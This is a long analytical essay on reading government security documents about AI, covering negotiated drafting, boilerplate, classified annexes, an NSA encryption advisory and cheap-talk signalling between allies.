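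Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager noticed the pattern in courts where several judges decide a case together, and the philosopher Philip Pettit extended it to groups in general and named it. In 2002 Pettit and Christian List proved that no voting rule can guarantee that a group's answers will be consistent with one another if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives all members equal weight, and decides every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

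A group can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. The chair might hold votes on only the first two questions and work out the third from the answers, in which case the armed forces hold the model back. Or he might hold a vote only on what to do, in which case they go ahead with it. The government ends up with opposite policies even though the three agencies have the same opinions in both cases.

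Each agency comments on the passages of a draft that concern it. Officials in Washington don't vote on sentences, but this process is close enough to separate votes for the problem to arise. A competent drafter would notice a contradiction this plain, and Schadlow regarded removing real inconsistencies as part of her job. But the usual way of fixing a contradiction may mislead readers more than the contradiction would have.

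Suppose the chair quietly drops the third answer. The published paragraph then states that the model could escape control and that the armed forces should hold back any model that could. A reader will conclude that the government wants to hold the model back, although two of the three agencies oppose that. If the chair drops the second answer instead, the paragraph states that the model could escape control and that the armed forces will use it anyway. The government then looks reckless, although only the army holds both views. A reader who treats either version as one person's opinion will misjudge the government, and the text will give no sign of the mistake.

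A reader can infer less from a text that several agencies negotiated than from one with a single author. If a single author believes two things, it is fair to suppose that she accepts what obviously follows from them. With a negotiated text, it is safer to read each sentence as something a majority, or an unopposed minority, was willing to print, and to look for separate evidence that the government accepts what follows from it.

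### Measuring reuse

Drafters also copy old wording to save work. Obama's writers began by reading the 2002 and 2006 strategies in detail to decide where theirs should differ, and they took phrases from his speeches. Wording carried over with little or no fresh judgment is boilerplate, and a reader who recognizes it will not mistake it for a new conclusion by officials.

A simple way to measure copying is to break each text into overlapping sequences of three words, and then to divide the number of sequences that appear in both texts by the number that appear in either. Take two short sentences:

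AI poses serious risks to national security.

AI poses serious risks to our economy.

Each sentence has seven words and therefore five three-word sequences. Both sentences share the first three, "AI poses serious," "poses serious risks" and "serious risks to," but not the last two. Counting the shared sequences only once leaves seven different sequences, so the score is three out of seven, or 43 percent.

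Analysts compare three-word sequences because single words produce too many accidental matches. Two unrelated papers on defense will both contain "security" and "the," but they are much less likely to share hundreds of three-word sequences unless someone copied text or both papers repeat the same official names.

The measure compares only wording, though. "Thinking machines could gravely endanger the country" means much the same as the first sentence but scores zero against it, while "AI poses no serious risks to national security" means the opposite and scores 38 percent, because it shares three sequences out of eight. A high score over a long passage is good evidence that one writer copied from another or that both copied from a third, but a low score is weak evidence that they worked separately, because a writer can repeat a claim in entirely different words.

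The introductions to the 2025 and 2026 editions of the annual American threat assessment are nearly identical, a clear case of boilerplate. In both, the agencies promise "nuanced, independent, and unvarnished intelligence," a phrase that also appeared under Avril Haines, the director in the previous administration. The current leadership presumably does want to claim independence, but the phrase isn't evidence that anyone has thought about independence since 2021, because it would have appeared even if nobody had.

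### Where the claim about 2030 came from

American officials regularly state that China aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. The claim appears in these assessments, and a reader can trace most of its history.

The date comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, published in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020 and lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025. By 2030, its AI theory, technology and applications were to reach a world-leading level overall, and China was to be the world's "primary" center of AI innovation, in the usual English translation. The Chinese word can mean either "main" or "major," and Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "the main center" and the more modest "a major center."

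The State Council did not list displacing the United States among its goals. That goal is a fair inference, since only one country can be at the top. But believing that a rival wants to excel is different from believing that it wants to push another country aside, and the two beliefs call for different responses.

In March 2025 the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy "designed to displace the United States" as the most influential country in AI by 2030. American analysts normally use "almost certainly" to mean a probability of 95 percent or more. In a shorter version published a year later, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2026) called China "the most capable competitor in the AI space" and wrote that it aimed to displace the U.S. "as the global AI leader by 2030."

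Each sentence contains 21 three-word sequences, and the two share only one, "to displace the," out of 41 distinct sequences. Part of the difference is spelling. If the drafters had written out "United States" both times, the sentences would have shared five sequences out of 38, which is still low for two statements of the same claim with the same date.

The 2026 version dropped the words "almost certainly". The agencies may have grown more confident, but it seems at least as likely that an editor was shortening a long sentence, because the rest of it got shorter too. The agencies cite no source for the claim in either year, so readers can't tell from the wording whether it rests on secret reports about what Chinese leaders intend or restates an eight-year-old public plan.

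From there the claim spread by copying. In the written statement for the Senate hearing, ODNI (2026) repeated the sentence, changing only "in the AI space" to "in this field," so the two versions share 16 sequences out of 25. Gabbard, the director, made the same claim to the House the next day. *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, a Cipher Brief article published after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, credits the claim to the threat assessment but quotes the words "in this field," which are from the written statement.

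### Counting copies

The claim had now appeared in two assessments, two statements to Congress and a magazine article. A reader who saw it in all five might easily think the evidence for it was growing.

The invented government's warning shows how far wrong this can go. Three copies, treated as independent, took the estimate from 30 percent to about 50. With five copies, each multiplying the starting odds of 3 to 7 by 4/3, the same mistake gives:

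3/7 × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 1.8

Odds of 1.8 to 1 are a probability of about 64 percent. If one office wrote the warning and four others copied it without considering it, the probability should still be 36 percent.

Real copies often provide a little evidence, because an official who disagreed strongly might have removed the warning. Suppose each later office would keep the warning 95 percent of the time if the government is worried and 90 percent of the time if it isn't. Each copy then multiplies the odds that the government is worried by about 1.06, and four copies raise the estimate to only a little over 41 percent.

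The three-word measure can catch the most obvious copies, but two statements with a low score aren't necessarily independent. The 2025 and 2026 sentences on China would look independent from their wording alone. But they share a date and the idea of displacement, which suggests that the 2026 drafters had the old claim in mind or went back to the same source.

### Why edits tell more than standing text

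An old sentence that survives because nobody objected to it is weak evidence of what officials now believe. A change is better evidence, because someone had to want it enough to propose it and the drafter had to accept it, often over the objections of an agency that preferred the old wording. This is another reason to compare successive editions.

Company reports allow a larger test of this idea than government documents can. Firms listed on American stock exchanges must publish annual and quarterly reports, and most write each one by updating the previous one. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), the economists Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier ones, using four measures of how similar the wording was. They then calculated what an investor would have earned by buying shares in the companies that had changed their reports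 least and betting against those that had changed them most.

The investor would have earned up to 1.88 percent a month more than the strategy's risks would explain, or more than 22 percent a year. Rewritten reports also tended to come before worse profits and even bankruptcies. Changes to the passages on risks, lawsuits, and the chief executive and finance chief were especially informative. Hardly anyone had compared the new reports with the old ones, so share prices barely reacted when the reports came out and moved only months later, when the bad news arrived in some other form.

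That is strong evidence that edits are worth reading. The changes managers made reflected something they knew, and readers who looked only at the latest text missed it. But governments differ from companies in ways that make the evidence less applicable to their documents.

Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out a risk it knows about, so its lawyers have a reason to update the text as soon as the facts change. No one can sue a president for leaving an old paragraph about AI in his strategy, so governments probably make fewer of the changes their beliefs would justify than companies do. Governments also make more changes for other reasons. A new president brings new writers and wants a document that sounds like him, while a company's reports usually come from much the same lawyers and accountants as the year before.

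Cohen and his colleagues also had thousands of companies, enough for harmless rewording to average out. For any single company the signal was faint, since a share price can easily move 2 percent in a day for reasons unrelated to the annual report. Someone comparing two American threat assessments has only one pair of documents. A computer's similarity score won't help much there, as the rewritten sentence about 2030 shows. The reader has to judge whether each change altered the claim or only the wording.

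Even when a change in wording changes the meaning, the policy may stay the same. Bush's 2002 strategy announced that the United States might strike terrorists before they could use weapons of mass destruction, and the passage caused an outcry. Stolberg reports that for the 2006 edition, the president wanted to "take the edge off" the statements on pre-emption without changing the substance of the policy. A reader who compared the two editions would have been right to judge the softer wording deliberate, but might then have wrongly concluded that Bush had become less willing to strike first.

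Insiders can find edits just as hard to interpret, so outsiders shouldn't be sure of their own readings. The 2025 strategy does not mention North Korea. Schadlow, who wrote the same president's previous strategy, told Statecraft that she didn't know why. Perhaps the draft never reached someone who would have noticed the gap, or perhaps the White House was keeping its options open for talks. She leaned toward the second explanation.

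The invented government illustrates how much such alternatives matter. A worried government might add a new AI warning to an old document in 15 percent of editions, and an unworried one in 5 percent. A new warning would then triple the odds that the government is worried, raising the reader's estimate from 30 percent to 56 percent. But if an election has just brought in new writers who are rearranging everything, an unworried government might add such a warning 12 percent of the time. The same edit would then raise the estimate only to 35 percent, about as much as an ordinary printed warning would.

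The 2026 threat assessment contains an edit of this kind. The agencies organized the 2025 edition by actor, with criminals and terrorists first and then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It treated AI as something those actors used, and a danger from the technology itself had no obvious place. The 2026 edition has a chapter on technology, and its section on AI includes the line about making sure that humans "maintain control of the machines." The agencies may have become more worried, or they may have needed material for the new section. The new outline can't be the whole explanation, though, because the drafters chose to add a caution when they could have filled the section with competition and computer chips, which already take up most of it.

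The sentence changed again in the written statement for the Senate. Gabbard's staff copied the assessment's definition of AI almost word for word, but where the agencies had written only about keeping control, the statement adds Gabbard's warning about machines that might act on their own against Americans' interests. Nothing in the assessment's section on AI is that specific. Because someone added the warning within days to a text that was mostly copied, it is better evidence of somebody's belief than the sentences around it. A reader can't tell from the two texts whether the agencies held that belief or only one person in the director's office did.

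## What classification removes from public view

Gabbard's warning to the Senate about machines that might act against Americans' interests may have been based on secret reports, or only on a general worry. Her staff couldn't have quoted any such reports in a public statement. Classification can remove from public view the evidence behind a statement, the doubts about it, or the whole subject.

What officials keep secret is not always more frightening than what they publish. In a few cases outsiders later saw the secret version, or learned enough to guess at it, and it was more frightening in only some of them.

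### Two presidential memoranda on AI

A classified annex is a secret part of a directive or report whose main text is public. Joe Biden and Donald Trump each announced one in their orders on AI in national security.

In October 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), also called NSM-25. It gave officials three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security with safeguards, and to build an international framework for governing it. It made the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested. The institute's tests were to be unclassified and to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy." Other agencies were to run classified tests in their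 own fields.

In June 2026, Trump replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" with NSPM-11. He complained in the White House text that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy." He kept a demand for testing but dropped the aim of an international framework, and instead asked the State Department for a strategy on working with allies against threats from foreign AI. He also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, though agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year.

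Biden disclosed that his annex dealt with "additional sensitive national security issues," including how to counter adversaries' use of AI when it endangered the United States. Trump disclosed less, promising an annex within 90 days on "sensitive national security issues" without specifying the issues or who would write it, although the paragraphs before and after assign their tasks to officials by title.

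The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether officials have issued the annex. Trump did not require them to announce it, so the public may be unable to tell whether they finished it on time or never started. It is also unclear whether Biden's annex lapsed when Trump rescinded its memorandum, or whether officials kept following parts of it until they had a replacement.

The subject Biden gave shows that some officials thought an adversary's use of AI could endanger the country, and that they had instructions or information about it that they didn't want the adversary to read. It doesn't show how likely they thought the danger was, which adversary they had in mind, or whether "countering" meant better defenses, espionage or sabotage. The word "including" also allows for other subjects, and a reader can't tell whether, or at what length, the annex discussed AI systems escaping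 human control.

The mere existence of an annex is even weaker evidence. Governments mostly classify plans, sources and methods, and a president would probably want a secret annex to an order about spying and weapons whatever he thought of AI. The invented government in the earlier example had a 30 percent chance of taking some AI risk seriously. If a worried government would attach a secret annex to such an order 90 percent of the time and an unworried one 80 percent of the time, learning that the annex exists raises that estimate only to about 33 percent.

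In the public part of NSPM-11, Trump told the intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, so his vagueness doesn't suggest that adversaries' AI had stopped mattering. The details of that work would fit naturally in an annex. He also allowed for some secrecy in the agencies' standard methods for testing AI. A reader might one day know that the government tests models for a particular failure without knowing how hard the test is or how many models fail it.

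### Iraq in October 2002

Outsiders have at most a label for each of the two AI annexes, but they can read large parts of both the secret and the public text of one notorious assessment.

In October 2002, a week before Congress voted on the use of force against Iraq, the CIA published a white paper on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The intelligence agencies had just finished a secret National Intelligence Estimate, their definitive joint judgment, on the same subject. The government released parts of it after the invasion. In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller compared the two texts and found these differences, among others.

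| Secret estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs | "Iraq has continued" them |
| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of four named chemical agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" of chemical agents |
| Dissents from the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau | "Most analysts assess" or "most analysts believe" |
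| A box of confidence levels, with "low confidence" about when Saddam Hussein would use the weapons | No confidence levels |
| A judgment that he was unlikely to attack the United States secretly, or to arm al-Qaeda, unless he feared for his regime | No such judgment |
| "We lack specific information on many key aspects" of the programs | No such admission |

The white paper left the words "we judge" or "we assess" out of five key findings. An editor might cut those words as redundant, but the treatment of the dissents is harder to excuse. "Most analysts" suggests that a few individuals disagreed, when whole agencies had rejected some of the claims. The State Department's intelligence bureau had explained at length its objections to the claims about Iraq's nuclear program. The white paper also added material that was not in the estimate. Where the estimate held that Iraq could deliver biological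 agents by bomb, missile or aerial sprayer, for example, the white paper said the targets might include "the US Homeland."

Other omissions made the public version less alarming. It left out the agencies' judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents, and their mention of "clandestine reporting" on Iraq's purchases of chemicals. The second omission, at least, looks like ordinary protection of sources. Overall, though, the public got a more confident and more threatening picture than the agencies had given each other. That picture was wrong, as inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion.

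Deletion can't fully explain why the white paper lacks the finished estimate's caveats. In 2008 the National Security Archive, a private research group in Washington, published a July 2002 draft of the white paper. The agencies began the estimate only in September, after senators asked for one. Some of the white paper's flat statements may therefore be older than the estimate's hedged ones, and the fault may lie partly with people who had the caveats in front of them in October and did not add them. That hardly improves the agencies' record, but it means that a public document and a secret one on the same subject can be drafted separately, so a difference between them isn't always a deletion.

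In 2026 the American agencies dropped the words "almost certainly" from their claim about China and 2030. The Iraq case shows that a hedge missing from the public text can remain in the secret one, so the agencies may have a classified version that keeps those words or includes a dissent. Since 2007 a directive has required American analysts to explain how uncertain they are, which probably makes a repeat on the scale of 2002 less likely. But the 2026 assessment gave no confidence level for its line about keeping human control of the machines, and readers don't know whether every agency would have put it the same way.

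### The secret strategies of the Cold War

Strategies provide a longer but messier record than the single case of Iraq. Chin and colleagues assembled 23 American strategy documents from 1977 to 2022. The first four, two from Jimmy Carter and two from Ronald Reagan, were secret when written. The 19 since January 1987 were public and name an average of 52 countries each.

That is more than a quarter of the world's countries, which fits Logan and Friedman's complaint that officials mention nearly everything. Publication could easily have this effect. Officials don't need to flatter anyone in a secret document, but a foreign ministry that can read the strategy will look for its own country's name, and an American ambassador will have to explain if it is missing.

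The two groups also come from different periods. All four secret strategies date from the Cold War, while 15 of the 19 public ones appeared after the Soviet Union collapsed. Drafters who had one overwhelming rival had less need to discuss other countries, and after 1991 there were more countries to discuss. One of the four secret strategies, Carter's of January 1981, only amended his earlier one. If the public strategies range more widely than the secret ones did, secrecy may explain some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from the numbers.

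Reagan's documents allow a closer comparison, because he issued a secret strategy in September 1986 and his first public one four months later, when the country faced the same rival. The comparison is still imperfect, since his staff prepared the public document in a hurry, to satisfy a new law and during the Iran-Contra scandal. According to Chin and colleagues, the public document did little more than record current thinking.

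Classification can hide a government's aims as well as its fears and doubts. In 1982 Reagan's officials adopted a secret strategy to make the Soviet Union "bear the brunt of its economic shortcomings" and to encourage nationalist movements inside it. Tom Reed, who drafted the document, concluded at a National Security Council meeting that the United States was helping to encourage "the dissolution of the Soviet Empire." A government might likewise publish its worries about a rival's AI systems and classify its plans to interfere with them.

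Secret papers are not necessarily candid. Before Carter's 1977 strategy, the political scientist Samuel Huntington led a classified study of the balance with Moscow. He and other early contributors hoped to "scare the Carter administration into greater respect for the Soviet menace." NSC-68, which was meant to be "clearer than truth," was also secret, and its first readers were inside the government. Officials also bargain in secret, and Carter's advisers were so divided over strategic forces that the 1977 directive left the question unresolved. Someone who obtained a secret paper on AI would still have to ask who wrote it and whom the author was trying to persuade.

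### A disputed strategy and a British assessment

In December 2025, days after the White House released its new national security strategy, Defense One reported that it had reviewed a longer, unpublished version. By its account, the longer text proposed working more closely with Austria, Hungary, Italy and Poland to pull them away from the European Union, and suggested a "Core 5" group of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied, "No alternative, private, or classified version exists."

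The denial is weak evidence, since the White House would have had reason to issue it whether or not it was true. Both accounts could be roughly true. Bush's staff went through about 65 drafts of the 2006 strategy, and Trump's may have written a longer text that he never approved. Such a draft would be evidence of what some of his drafters wanted, but not of an official judgment. If Kelly's statement was literally true, Trump had not yet complied with the law, which requires the president to send Congress the strategy in classified form.

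Britain's arrangement is more open. Ministers acknowledge that the national risk register has a classified counterpart, the National Security Risk Assessment, which officials use to plan for emergencies. The Cabinet Office draws the register from this assessment. In 2021 a House of Lords committee criticized the secrecy around the assessment and asked ministers to publish its contents unless they had a good reason not to. The 2023 register was fuller than earlier ones, though the Cabinet Office still held back some sensitive information.

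For most emergencies, a British reader can see at least an approximate version of the government's estimate. AI is an exception, because the 2023 register lists it among the long-running risks that have no public score. Officials may have kept a figure secret, or they may never have made one. Governments sometimes leave blanks in public documents because they don't know the answer, though readers tend to assume that a blank hides a secret number.

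### An order that gave away a secret

Officials sometimes have to reveal part of a secret because they need people to act on it. This happened with cryptography in December 2026.

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that would take an attacker far too long to solve. Post-quantum cryptography uses different problems, which cryptographers chose because they should be hard even for a future quantum computer. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and also protects the government's secret networks, told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer methods. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA explained that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use. It didn't name the affected methods. The same day, in a joint statement with two other government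 offices, the NSA assured the public there was no "immediate and widespread threat."

Within hours, specialists were trying to work out the secret from the instructions. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, pointed out that the agency had mentioned no progress in quantum computers, which suggested an attack that ordinary computers could run. He also noted that 256-bit elliptic curves, which protect most web connections that have not yet moved to newer methods, were among the methods operators were told to search for in their systems. RSA, an older method, was not on the list, and the agency accepted it and a larger elliptic curve as stopgaps. The agency also permitted a popular combination of an old method and a new one, against all its previous recommendations. Valsorda concluded that the 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought."

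Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, read the same list with less confidence. The agency's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and RSA with long keys, so he would have expected those choices "with or without a new attack," and the list was therefore almost no evidence for or against one. Hurst seems right, because the agency had asked operators to look for anything outside its two existing sets of approved methods, and the 256-bit curves were outside both.

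The permission to combine old and new methods is better evidence, because there the agency changed its position. But it is evidence that the agency was in a hurry, and it doesn't identify the broken method. The hurry could also have ordinary causes. Otto (2026) noted in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new equipment for national security networks had to use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January, only 30 days after the advisory. Hurst guessed that officials knew AI was getting better at mathematics and knew how long the government takes to change anything. Neither explanation accounts for the sentence about discoveries companies had already made. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare."

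Some readers connected the warning with the wrong discovery. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, and Otto linked the NSA's push to it. The guess was reasonable, since the research was public and concerned cryptography. Matishak and Martin were more cautious, noting that the agency had referred to more than one company and had left the new standards unchanged.

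The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cleared up part of the confusion. He confirmed a separate discovery that affected algorithms already in use and called it new and valid, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He refused to name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

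On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the American government, and these were the findings it had referred to on 2 December. They were unrelated to the attack Anthropic had published. Both companies were bringing forward their own move to post-quantum methods, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

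Specialists who concluded on 2 December that the government knew of a real weakness in current encryption were right, and they needed only the public texts to work it out. Valsorda's more specific claim about 256-bit curves may also be right, but neither the companies nor the agencies confirmed it. The instructions revealed that a secret existed and roughly how urgent the NSA thought it was, but they were a much less reliable guide to what the secret was.

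The NSA's public advisories also came late. Relaying a Reuters report, Faisal (2026) wrote in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google in November. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, described the same pause as a shutdown imposed by the agency. Either way, the NSA was apparently worried enough to stop research weeks before it warned the public. Anyone who searched its public advisories in early November would have found no sign of concern and might have concluded that the agency wasn't worried.

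The gap may be wider next time. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that the agency is considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research. Under the proposals, researchers doing sensitive code-breaking work would need security clearances, and the NSA would see significant findings first. Companies that had agreed to this could hardly publish a statement like that of 5 December without the agency's consent.

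Even that statement was partly the government's work. The companies had consulted officials on "what to disclose and when," and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the White House and the companies had coordinated their announcements to calm people down after a week of mixed messages. The companies are a good source on whether the weaknesses exist, since they found them. But their reassurance and the government's are closer to one piece of evidence than two about how worried the public should be.

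The two governments also gave different advice. The NSA told its audience to speed up at once. The NCSC urged action too, but kept its existing timetable, which calls for British organizations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Most of the difference probably comes from the audience, since American officials were addressing people who run military and intelligence networks, while British officials were addressing organizations of every kind. The British may also have received fewer details or judged the danger less pressing. A reader who took each instruction as a direct measure of alarm would infer a disagreement that may not exist.

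Still, an instruction has one advantage over a strategy as evidence, because it must be specific enough to follow. An official can express concern about AI in a strategy without saying what anyone should do, but a network operator who is ordered to replace equipment needs to know which equipment. The more exact the order, the harder it is to hide the reason for it. If a government came to believe that a certain kind of AI system might escape its operators, outsiders might first learn of it from a technical notice telling agencies to disconnect such systems by a certain date.

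### Alarm or doubt

In 2002 the government was seeking support for a war, and its secret assessment contained more doubt than its public one. In 2026 it was trying to prevent a panic, and it withheld a reason for alarm for some weeks. Knowing that part of a document is secret is therefore a reason to be less sure of an estimate of how worried officials are, but not to raise or lower it.

A classified version of the threat assessment's line about human control of the machines might describe cases in which AI systems had resisted their operators, or it might record that two agencies thought the idea far-fetched. The public sentence could be the same in both cases. What officials wanted from their readers at the time is a better clue to what was left out. An administration asking Congress for money to counter a danger has a motive to omit doubts. If it is urging its own agencies to adopt AI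 "without delay", it has more reason to omit the alarming cases.

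## Wording aimed at allies and rivals

Foreign governments read public security documents closely, and the government publishing one usually wants something from them. A government trying to persuade its allies to stop selling chip-making machines to China has a reason to describe Chinese AI as more threatening than its own analysts believe. If it is about to negotiate a trade deal with China, it has a reason to understate the threat.

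The motives differ for dangers that come from the technology itself. A government that wants other countries to slow down may exaggerate the chance of AI systems escaping control, and foreigners have to allow for that when reading Chinese statements on the subject. Governments may also keep quiet about faults in their own AI-dependent weapons, because an enemy could use that information to decide where to attack.

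### What an ally can believe

Cheap talk is a statement that its author can make without any direct sacrifice or penalty, whether or not it is true. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has information and a receiver who has to act on it. In the model, cheap talk can still convey information if the two want roughly similar things, but only in broad categories.

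Suppose one government knows how serious some AI risk is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ally knows only that every level is equally likely, and wants its response to match the risk, so that a risk of 0.6 gets a response of 0.6. The first government wants the ally's response to be 0.1 higher than the risk, perhaps because it would share the damage if the ally did too little.

If the ally believed any number it heard, a government that knew the risk was 0.6 would report 0.7. The ally would learn to subtract 0.1, the government would then add 0.2, and soon the ally could not infer the risk from the number reported.

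Two vague words can survive where exact numbers can't. Let the government say "low" when the risk is below some cutoff c and "high" when it is above. An ally that hears "low" knows only that the risk is between 0 and c, so it responds at the middle of that range, c/2. When it hears "high," it responds at (1 + c)/2. At the cutoff itself the government must be equally happy with both responses, or it would be tempted to use the wrong word for risks close by. The response it wants there, c + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

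c + 0.1 = ½ × [c/2 + (1 + c)/2]

The solution is c = 0.3. The ally responds at 0.15 when it hears "low" and at 0.65 when it hears "high."

A third word, such as "moderate," would not keep a distinct meaning. In *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, Dean (2017) derives a rule for the widths of the ranges. In this example, each range has to be 0.4 wider than the one below it, which is four times the difference between what the two governments want. Three ranges would have to be more than 0, 0.4 and 0.8 wide, which adds up to more than the whole scale.

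An alarmed statement therefore covers every risk from 0.3 to 1. An ally that wants to know whether the risk is above 0.8 starts with a 20 percent chance, and hearing "high" raises it only to 29 percent. Hearing "low" rules it out. "Low" is more informative because this government would rather not say it, which makes it a mild statement against interest. For a government that wants a weaker response than its reader does, the cutoff moves to 0.7 and the pattern reverses. Its warnings are more informative because its reassurances cover every risk from 0 to 0.7.

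The closer the two sides' wishes are, the more they can tell each other. No statement can be believed if the difference is 0.25 or more, but three words can remain credible at 0.05 and seven at 0.01. Communication isn't guaranteed even when it is possible. Dean points out that there is always another stable outcome, which economists call babbling, in which the receiver ignores everything and the sender therefore has no reason to choose words carefully. He adds that the words themselves are arbitrary, and that the names of football teams would work as well.

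A government that publishes its strategy addresses many foreign readers at once, and this can make it more honest. The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied cheap talk with two audiences in 1989. Suppose the government wants its ally to respond 0.1 more strongly than the ally would choose, and a rival to respond 0.1 less strongly, because a frightened rival might start a race. It has to tell both the same thing and cares equally about both. If, as the model assumes, its loss from each response is the square of the gap between that response and the one it wants, any exaggeration gains less with the ally than it loses with the rival, so the government does best by reporting the exact truth.

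That result depends on a neat balance that real governments rarely have, and on readers who know what the sender wants. An official in Tokyo reading an American document on AI has to guess the size of the American bias and sometimes its direction. Governments also deal with one another for decades, so an ally that catches one exaggerating can discount its next warning. This penalty, which the model omits, probably makes real statements somewhat more informative than the two-word example suggests.

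### Costly signals and indices

One way to be believed is to send a costly signal, an act or commitment that would be too burdensome for someone who did not mean it. In the late 1990s the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds. A leader who *sinks costs* takes on the burden now, whatever happens later, for instance by mobilizing troops. A leader who *ties hands* suffers only if he fails to do what he said, for instance by making a public threat that would embarrass him at home if he backed down.

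A government worried about AI could sink costs by building an expensive laboratory to test models, or by keeping a useful weapon out of service until the tests are finished. It could tie its hands by signing a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into its data centers, which might cost almost nothing as long as the government keeps to it. Fearon concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands makes war more likely because a leader who has promised in public to fight finds it hard to back down.

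An expensive step is evidence that a government means what it says only if the step would be a greater burden on a government that doesn't. A rich country that wants a testing laboratory to help its companies sell their products would build one whether or not it feared AI. Foreigners could learn little about that fear from the laboratory, even though it was expensive.

Another political scientist, Robert Jervis, drew a different distinction in 1970, between signals and indices. A signal is a statement or act whose meaning rests on an understanding between the two sides, so a liar can send it as easily as an honest person. An index is something the observer believes is tied to the other side's real abilities or intentions and would be hard to fake. A minister who announces that his government takes loss of control seriously is sending a signal. If his ministry is also hiring engineers who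 know how to shut down a runaway system, the hiring is an index, even though nobody meant foreigners to see it.

An index can take little effort to produce, and it works best when the people producing it aren't thinking about the observer. The National Security Agency's December 2026 order to speed up the move to new encryption was close to an index, because the agency wrote it to get equipment replaced. But Jervis warned that governments can manipulate indices once they know who is watching. If foreign analysts start counting a ministry's job advertisements, the ministry can advertise jobs it doesn't intend to fill.

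### Deeds, private words and public words in Berlin

Theories of costly signals usually treat public statements as more credible than private ones, since leaders face consequences for breaking public promises. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested this on the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force the Western powers out of West Berlin. They collected more than 18,000 declassified documents to study what made the White House think the Soviets were willing to use force.

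For private statements, they used 3,977 State Department cables, including reports of conversations with Soviet officials. For public statements, they used 10,715 Soviet broadcasts and press releases translated by an American monitoring service. They drew the White House's own view from 3,726 internal documents in the Eisenhower and Kennedy libraries. For actions, they used the *New York Times*, where they found 91 hostile acts, including the building of the Berlin Wall, seven nuclear or missile tests and 81 cases of halted or detained military convoys and transports.

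According to their April 2018 draft, Katagiri and Min divided the documents into 300-word passages, read about 1,900 of them, and marked whether each showed a willingness to use force over Berlin. They trained software on these judgments, used it to classify the rest, and compared the totals week by week. The table shows the long-run effect of one more act or threat on the number of White House documents expressing concern, as a percentage of the weekly average of about 2.5.

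| | Counting all Soviet statements | Counting only senior officials' statements |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile act | +12 to +16% | +12 to +15% |
| A private threat | +1.6 to +2.6% | +5 to +8% |
| A public threat | −1.1 to −0.6% | +1.8 to +2.8% |

(The ranges show the results with and without allowances for American elections, other disputes with Moscow and the change of president.)

Hostile acts had the largest effect, private threats from senior officials had roughly half as much, and the effect of public threats was too small to distinguish from zero. Public statements also varied more in how threatening they were. Katagiri and Min think this is because Soviet leaders were addressing several audiences at once and made so many statements that hardly anyone in Washington could keep up. Farrell and Gibbons had shown that a second audience can keep a sender honest, but in Berlin the extra audiences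 seem mainly to have made the message harder to interpret.

Public commitments also bound the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev less than the theory suggests. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. They stayed, and by the following May he had withdrawn the ultimatum. One historian who read the Soviet records called his declaration "ninety percent improvisation."

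One limit of the study is that it measures how often White House staff wrote about Soviet resolve. They would have written memos about a halted convoy even if it changed nobody's mind, because somebody had to decide how to respond. The study also shows what persuaded Washington, which may differ from what was true. Actions can also mislead. Katagiri and Min recount how Richard Nixon put American forces on high alert in October 1973 to warn Moscow away from the war in the Middle East. Many Soviet leaders concluded that he was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

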